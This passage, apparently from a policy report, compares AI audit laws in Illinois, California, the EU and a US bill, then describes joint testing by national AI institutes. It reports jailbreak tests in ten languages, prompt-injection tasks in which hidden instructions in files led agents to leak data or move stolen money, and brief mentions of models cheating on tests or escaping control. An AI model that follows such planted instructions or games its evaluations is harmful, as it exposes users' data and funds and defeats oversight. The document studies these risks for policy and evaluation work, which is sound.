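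LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 for the law in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

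The act concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would not meet this definition.

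From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describes any material deviations and explains the reasons for them. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

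The act's weakness is that each company writes its own framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the use of outside evaluators, but the act sets no minimum level of safety. If one company promised to hold back any model that helps untrained people make a pathogen in 5% of trials, and another set its limit at 50%, an auditor could truthfully report that both had complied. The accord has a similar flaw, but in Illinois the framework is public, so readers could at least compare the two limits.

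The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because failing to follow their own framework is an offence. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the risk of embarrassment may not deter it.

### What the auditor sees and the public reads

Illinois auditors will have a legal right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may restrict copying and note-taking, or make auditors read documents on its premises. The act doesn't mention running tests on a model or interviewing staff, so auditors may have to argue for either.

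Staff who talk to auditors may also lack protection. The act forbids retaliation against safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list auditors among the recipients. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. An employee in the position he describes could not rely on this clause for conversations with an auditor.

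Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency, which administers the act, are also entitled only to the redacted version, so they would struggle to check whether a redaction was justified unless they obtained the full report another way, such as through a lawsuit. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

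Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A bad audit report could give the attorney general evidence that a company broke its own framework, but it is not an offence in itself. The act does not allow the state to stop a release because of what an auditor found.

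### California's optional verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California's earlier frontier safety law, SB 53, has no audit requirement either.

The first of the new laws creates a category of approved auditor, the independent verification organisation. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies. By 1 January 2028 it must publish application requirements and criteria, and set procedures for suspending or removing a verifier. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. A verifier may charge that company market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend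 on the result.

Under SB 813, each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that could affect its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so the public could learn almost nothing from these reports about the models it examines.

A verified developer gets only a small legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records and the hospital sued, the developer could cite its audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the hospital could reply that the auditor never tested agents with access to medical records. The court would have to weigh both.

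An early version of the bill may have offered developers much more. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) summarizes that version and describes a legal presumption that could have protected the developers of certified models from liability. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a later draft would have created a state commission with two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for companies that substantially exceeded it. The legislature also dropped this useful idea, which could have let customers distinguish a basic pass from a demanding one.

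### A registry for auditors

The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Covered audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of what a new model can do, like those METR runs, would probably not count.

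Registration is much weaker than accreditation. Auditors submit a description of their services, the standards they use and any certifications they hold, and the agency gives them a number without first examining their competence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

Those rules are stricter than the registration process. Auditors may not audit systems they helped to build, and a firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe its limitations, including any material gaps in access or evidence. Apollo promised something similar in its agreement with OpenAI, and California will require it by law. But the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

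Legislators weakened one rule before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

Even a modest registry costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

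### The EU's Code of Practice

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws, which mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a commitment to hire outside evaluators, but the AI Act itself does not require developers to do so.

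The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. The AI Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that refuse must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

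Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test for a given risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model on that risk. It can also skip the test if it searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. In that case, the company must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

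The first exception makes sense for minor updates, but it relies on the developer's judgement that nothing important has changed. As AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview, even versions with the same name can differ. The second exception is realistic, because qualified evaluators are scarce. But a developer could make its own search fail by offering evaluators three days of access and demanding the right to approve their report.

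Signatories that use no outside evaluator have to explain why to the Commission's AI Office, which gives officials a chance to spot such abuses. The Code also calls for continued outside access after release, including to a model's most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards.

### The Commission's power to inspect

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, whether or not a company signed the Code. It can evaluate a model to settle doubts about compliance that the company's documents leave open, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses.

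If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Unlike METR and AISI, the Commission doesn't need developers' permission, so a developer unhappy with one evaluation can't keep the Commission out of the next. But it has to find people competent enough to use this access, and it may face political pressure, since most leading developers are American. Its powers are only a few months old, so it isn't yet clear how often it will use them or how much it will tell the public about its findings.

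### The FRONTIER Act

The closest American equivalent, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's two main tiers. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, undergo an annual compliance audit and publish the redacted report. Those minimum requirements would close the main gap in the Illinois law.

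A very large developer, defined as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier, which would have access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This goes well beyond checking whether the company followed its own plan.

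The judgement is also very hard to make. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected harm only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One verifier might estimate 1% and another 3%, and no current test could show which was right. If developers may choose their verifier, they will have a reason to pick the one with the lower estimate. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

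Under the bill, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. The developer could challenge the order, and the secretary would have to justify it. Executive Order 14409 did not create this power. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which might prevent another improvised shutdown like that of Claude Fable 5.

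Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and breaking an emergency order up to $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea of independent verifiers, still wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom is not neutral about the bill, but it is right that there is a gap. If a verifier found serious weaknesses that fell short of an emergency, the secretary's strongest power would not apply.

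The bill may not pass. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), describes it as the strongest federal proposal so far but unlikely to fully satisfy either safety advocates or big technology companies. In mid-September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

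If it passed, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier safety audits, including Illinois's SB 315. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois might never receive an audit report. Developers would face stronger duties, but supporters of the Illinois law would have to trust federal officials to enforce them.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who must accept review | What the reviewer can see | Who chooses the reviewer | What must become public | What can follow a bad result |
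|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer | Details about auditors, but no findings | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
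| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, with two exceptions | Enough of the model and related information to test it properly | The developer | Summaries of safety documents, where necessary | The developer must reconsider the risk; the Commission may step in |
| European Commission under the AI Act | Any provider the Commission decides to evaluate | The model, including its source code | The Commission | No general duty to publish evaluations | Restriction, withdrawal or fines of up to 3% of turnover |
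| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large developers | Unredacted records at any time, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed verifiers in the top tier | A redacted audit report | Daily fines; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

The Commission is the most independent of developers, and the FRONTIER Act would give private reviewers the broadest continuous access. Among laws in force or due to take effect, Illinois's imposes the clearest duty to publish.

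### Does a mandate stop companies from opting out?

The best argument for mandatory audits is that the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to volunteer for one. When audits are voluntary, a company without a report might be hiding something, or might only be busy or short of money. A mandate makes a missing report a violation, which customers can treat as a warning. It also removes the competitive disadvantage of volunteering.

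Pritzker made a broader version of this argument when he signed SB 315. He said the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability", the Daily Herald reported.

This works only if skipping the audit costs more than a bad report would. Suppose a company expects a critical report to cost it $50 million in lost contracts. In Illinois, it could refuse three annual audits and pay at most $7 million in fines. Few companies would probably do so, because refusing would alarm their customers, but the fines alone would not stop them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single year of refusal could cost $365 million.

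Illinois's audit mandate exempts any model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however dangerous it is. The FRONTIER Act starts from the same figure and would let officials raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power than that, neither measure would cover those models. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold.

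And participation doesn't guarantee honesty, as Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits showed.

### Immature methods and box-ticking

Critics can fairly ask what auditors would check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to build, and that experts have reached little agreement on the main risks. A law that requires a particular test could force companies to keep running it after models have learned to recognise it or cheat on it.

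None of these laws prescribes a fixed test. Illinois's law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California's requires its agency to revise the criteria regularly. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it licenses organisations to judge a company's framework instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Avoiding such detail is a good reason to prefer licensed verifiers to a fixed test.

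But this flexibility could also allow superficial audits. Auditors have generally accepted standards for checking accounts, developed over a long time, but nothing comparable for deciding whether an AI agent might escape its developer's control. Until such standards exist, an Illinois auditor could satisfy the law by confirming that the company has a framework, has put somebody in charge of it and has filed its documents on time. The company would pass, and readers would learn very little about its models. New York City's narrow audit law for hiring tools suggests that this risk is real.

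Lawmakers could reduce the risk of box-ticking by requiring auditors to test at least some of a company's claims. If a company claims in its framework that monitors watch every agent, the auditor could start an agent in a sandbox and see whether anyone notices when it breaks a rule.

### The burden on smaller firms

An audit costs roughly the same for any company, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 40% of the revenue of a startup earning $5 million, but only 0.4% of the revenue of a company at the Illinois threshold. The threshold therefore answers most of the objection that audits burden small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, making the same point about his bill, which he says covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

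Small auditors may have more reason to complain than small developers. California lets licensed accountants satisfy several of AB 1405's rules by following their own professional standards, while a small technical group would have to meet those rules directly. That could favour accounting firms over technical specialists.

Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo named third-party auditing as one of the few ideas that both large AI developers and safety advocates support. The developers' support could mean that the proposals are reasonable, or that they expect the audits to be easy.

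### Audits as a legal shield

Companies might also support audits because they hope for protection in court. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival bill introduced five months before Pritzker signed SB 315, would protect developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report. They would be liable for critical harms only if they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could meet the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 offers no such protection and leaves developers' other legal duties in place.

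There is a reasonable case for giving audited companies some legal benefit. Under a law such as SB 813, which makes audits voluntary, that benefit might be the main reason to hire a verifier. A developer that has paid for a demanding audit and fixed every problem it found has been more careful than one that did nothing, and a court should be able to take that into account.

Full protection would be a mistake, however. It would give companies a strong reason to choose a lenient verifier, because they would be buying immunity along with the certificate. People harmed by the model could also no longer show in court that the audit was poor. California's compromise avoids these problems by letting a court examine what the verifier tested. But jurors may still trust a certificate they cannot check, as participants in the labelling experiments did.

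All these arguments are still predictions, because Illinois companies don't have to hire their first auditors until 2028 and California's compulsory registration starts a year later. Illinois will publish its first annual report on safety incidents by January 2029, but the act does not require that report to evaluate the audits. To find out whether the audits work, someone will have to compare the published audit reports with the problems that come to light afterwards.

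## Joint tests by national AI institutes

A test result deserves more trust if a second competent team would get the same one. Since late 2024, national AI institutes have been checking whether their results agree by testing the same models together. The results often differed, sometimes because of a fault in the test software and sometimes because the teams had set up the same test in different but defensible ways.

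Institutes also have practical reasons to cooperate. Developers sell the same models all over the world, and no institute has the staff or language skills to test them everywhere. An American team can run a test in Kiswahili, for example, but needs someone who speaks the language to tell whether the model's answer was dangerous, clumsy or meaningless.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes ran the first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of the work as "separate but complementary tests", which covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards. The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks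 after the model's release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results revealed significant shortcomings.

OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report that each institute ran its own tests, while the two worked together on methods and interpretation. Only the US institute reported biology results. Both tested the model on hacking and software development, but with different tasks.

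To test hacking, the American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges in which a model has to find and exploit a security hole to retrieve a hidden string. With ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 45% of them at least once, and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it kept private. Of the challenges rated suitable for a technical person without security training, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model 90%. Both solved 46% of the challenges at the level of a security apprentice.

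o1 therefore came first in the American test and no better than joint first in the British one. This doesn't mean that either institute made a mistake. The tasks differed, and so did the agent software, which lets a model run commands and see the results. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools, so both institutes adapted their software to help it, and they warned that their error bars did not cover the effect of such choices. The American lead was small, too. It amounted to 18 challenges against 14, and even if o1 solved everything the other model did, four extra successes would all favour one of two equally good models by luck about one time in eight.

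The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1's release, but wrote that nobody should read the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate to release. There is no public evidence that either test delayed or changed a launch.

### The international network

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network first met in San Francisco that November.

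The network has no legal powers, so it cannot demand a model from a developer, set a binding standard or stop a release. The European Commission can do some of these things under the AI Act, but only as the EU's regulator. The network's members can agree on methods, pool staff and publish what they learn. Their joint exercises have mostly been about methods.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Languages | Tasks |
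|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (October to November 2024) | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Fourteen on one benchmark | Three public benchmarks |
| Second (February 2025) | Every member except the US | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten | Up to 699 prompts per language |
| Third, fraud and data leaks (July 2025) | Every member except the US | Two unnamed models as agents, two as judges | Nine | 156 per language |
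| Third, hacking (July 2025) | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119, with ten attempts at each |

### How 90% became 96%

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran some easy tests on a public model from Meta to see whether they would get the same scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* shows that their scores differed.

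One test, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The three then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the software that picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on the length of the reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction, so more than half of the errors it had first recorded came from the test setup.

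The institutes also got different scores for the same model on SQuAD2.0, and debugging could not settle the disagreement because all three scores were correct measurements made with different prompts. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The British institute gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore's institute added four examples to basic instructions and got 77.5. The American institute had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt, and got 82.7.

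The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have caused part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking.

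Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, with only about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. English unexpectedly did worse than other languages on privacy. The paper names the two models but doesn't reveal which results belong to which, so a customer could not use it to choose between them.

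A literal translation can change what a prompt tests. One prompt about copyright involved the poetry of T.S. Eliot. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noted that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped to copy "The Waste Land" there would have done nothing wrong. Some answers in less widely supported languages were nonsense. One reply to a question in Telugu drifted into English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Such answers are harmless but give little evidence about a model's safeguards, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label for them.

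The exercise also tested whether another AI model could review the responses, which is much cheaper than paying people. The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most commonly because a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For example, someone asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test would need. The judge rated this answer acceptable because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

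### Fraud and leaked data

By July 2025 the network had moved on to agents, which are harder to test because they take actions as well as produce text. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two sets of tests. Singapore led the first set, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and was run in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

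Some tasks asked the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of prepared tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

Model A behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. Model B did so in 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. The highest of these rates was lower than the rate for the worst category in the second exercise. This suggests that models are less safe as agents than in conversation, although the two exercises also used different models and topics.

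Differences between individual languages are less certain. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Model A's English baseline also differs between chapters of the report, with a pass rate of 57.1% in Canada's and 60% in France's, perhaps because the two teams handled unclear cases differently.

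The results in Farsi show why a pass is hard to interpret. Both models were less safe in Farsi than in English when the user was malicious. When the user was innocent, both models, especially Model B, did better in Farsi, even if a tool's output contained a hidden malicious instruction. The Canadian reviewers thought this was because the models were less competent in Farsi. The models were worse at following the hidden instructions, and their tools failed more often, so they sometimes started a harmful task and could not finish it. The reviewers expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, which a government might miss if it read only the pass rate.

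AI judges did worse in this exercise than in the second. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers. If human reviewers passed 46 of 100 responses, and a judge wrongly passed 20 others and wrongly failed 5, the judge's pass rate would be 61%, and only a manual check would reveal the error.

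Human reviewers also disagreed, and could not always settle whether an agent that sent someone's medical details to a doctor had done its job or leaked private data. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to judge such cases before the test.

### Hacking tests with different settings

The British institute led the second half of the third exercise, in which the teams measured how much a hacking test's settings affect its result. They used Cybench and an easier set of 79 challenges called Intercode. They ran two open models, Models E and F, with standard settings and then changed one setting at a time.

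The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no statistically significant effect. Agents that lost their tool for running Python programs, for instance, usually ran them through the command line instead, which took many more tokens.

In the hacking tests, the institutes started from shared software and changed it deliberately, whereas in the first exercise they had made many choices separately, including some they didn't know mattered. This may explain why the hacking results seem to contradict the first exercise, in which small differences moved scores by several points.

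The temperature setting, which controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words, did matter. As the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. The report's list of key findings reverses this and describes Model F as the sensitive one. The detailed results are more likely to be right, because several separate analyses agree with them, so a tester who read only the key findings would probably adjust the wrong model.

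Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Model E often used up its tokens repeating plans that had already failed. The report cautions that more capable models might benefit from a higher limit. The finding no longer holds as general advice, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in 2026.

Faults in the test environment also lowered scores, making the models look weaker than they were. The instructions for one challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file that any web browser could reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. Searches of the Intercode records found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Most of those challenges were still solvable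 in other ways, so the faults don't explain every failure.

### Repeating, reproducing and interpreting

These exercises involved three different kinds of agreement, and a government that wants to rely on another country's test needs all of them.

Repeating a test with the same software and settings shows how much of the result is luck. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges in some of its ten attempts but not in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide. But repetition doesn't reveal a fault in the software. If Singapore had rerun its maths test a hundred times without fixing the code, it would have kept getting about 90%.

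A team reproduces a result when it gets the same result as another team, ideally using separately written software, as with Singapore's corrected 96.2% and the American 96.4%. Sharing software makes agreement easier to reach but less informative, because three institutes that run the same faulty challenge will get the same wrong number. Institutes would learn most by writing their tests separately, comparing the results, and only then sharing code to find out why the results differ, which is roughly what the first exercise did.

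Agreeing on what a result means is the hardest of the three. The British score of 73.3 on reading comprehension is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score of 82.7 is closer to what someone who worked at it could get. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the higher score is usually the better guide, because a serious attacker will make the effort. For a company choosing software to read contracts, the lower score may be more useful. If a rule set the limit at 80, the model would exceed it in the American test but not in the British one, even though neither institute had made a mistake.

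In its first report, the network suggests that institutes write down their methods before testing, agree on how to report negative results, and publish the range of scores that different setups produce. A range would be less convenient than a single number, but it would have given readers of the SQuAD2.0 results much more information.

None of the reports on the network's three exercises mentions an unreleased model or an effect on a release decision. This was partly deliberate, because every member can test a public model without negotiating with a developer. As a result, the exercises did more to improve later tests than to protect people from the models tested.

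### Washington's changing attitude

The United States helped lead the first exercise and hosted the network's first meeting. It is not among the participants in the second or third, although the hacking tests used the American institute's version of Cybench.

By the time of the third exercise, the Trump administration had removed the word "safety" from the US institute's name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that in 2026 NIST also dropped it from the name of a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. The network made a similar change at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, renaming itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* says the network's mandate changed too.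 Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* notes that the UK took over as coordinator.

The new name fits the three exercises fairly well, since they were always about measurement. But a body that exists to improve measurement has less reason to announce that a model is too dangerous to release.

The United States remains a member of the network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and find faults in a test. It builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That publication doesn't mention a new joint exercise, but members plan to work next on best practices for testing agents. Canada's institute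 also published an essay in favour of sharing as much as possible about evaluations, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI also still test some models together. Around July 2026, AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found to be worse at hacking than the leading American models. The US government has been more cautious about letting allies test unreleased American models.

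In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico story summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The argument is reasonable for a model that can find security holes, although a British tester might find some of those holes sooner without the wait.

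Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the British institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" that month, after the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards. Yet the administration dropped its request in October after British lobbying. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of the restored access, but NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release,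 Reversing Trump Policy* quoted him telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain has the best-funded institute in the network and long-standing arrangements with the developers, but it still lost access to at least one important model. The other members have less to bargain with. If the US government objected, they could keep testing public models together but would probably not get to test unreleased American ones.

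## Proposed designs for testing across borders

A country that can't test a model itself has to rely on somebody else's test or go without one. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed five ways to share the testing.

An imaginary model, Kestrel, makes the proposed designs easier to compare. A London company built it and wants to sell it in Japan, Singapore and the EU. Britain's AISI has tested it in English and found that it refuses 95% of requests for help with fraud. In Japanese it would refuse only 70%, but nobody knows this yet.

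### Shared methods and separate national tests

In the design closest to current practice, national institutes agree on how to test and then each run the tests themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how the international network of institutes could grow into this. According to the paper, the institutes will learn where their methods need harmonising by running real evaluations. If they agreed on the best steps for testing a particular danger, and each country wrote those steps into its own rules, the steps would become an international standard. Institutes could also specialise, one in biology, for example, and another in the internal workings of models.

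Kestrel's maker would give the British, Japanese and Singaporean institutes and the EU's AI Office access to it. Each would see its own raw results and decide what to share. Japan's institute would run the British test in Japanese and find the weak refusals. It could ask for a fix even if Singapore was satisfied, because no country would have to accept another's verdict.

However, the company would have to go through four rounds of testing, and four sets of officials would learn its secrets. Having each country specialise would reduce the work, but Japan would then have to trust Britain's biology results without checking them.

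Britain is promoting a version of this design. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the prime minister's proposed Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 countries to agree in November 2027. Its four safeguards are human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage those risks, and public benefit. According to the article, AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Those standards may matter more than the compact, because two governments could support "independent assessment" while giving their assessors very different access.

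The compact's form is still unclear. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico story, Burnham needs American and Chinese approval and will probably start with private talks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law. If other governments also wait, AISI will have no legal powers for at least another year.

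### One test, shared if the developer agrees

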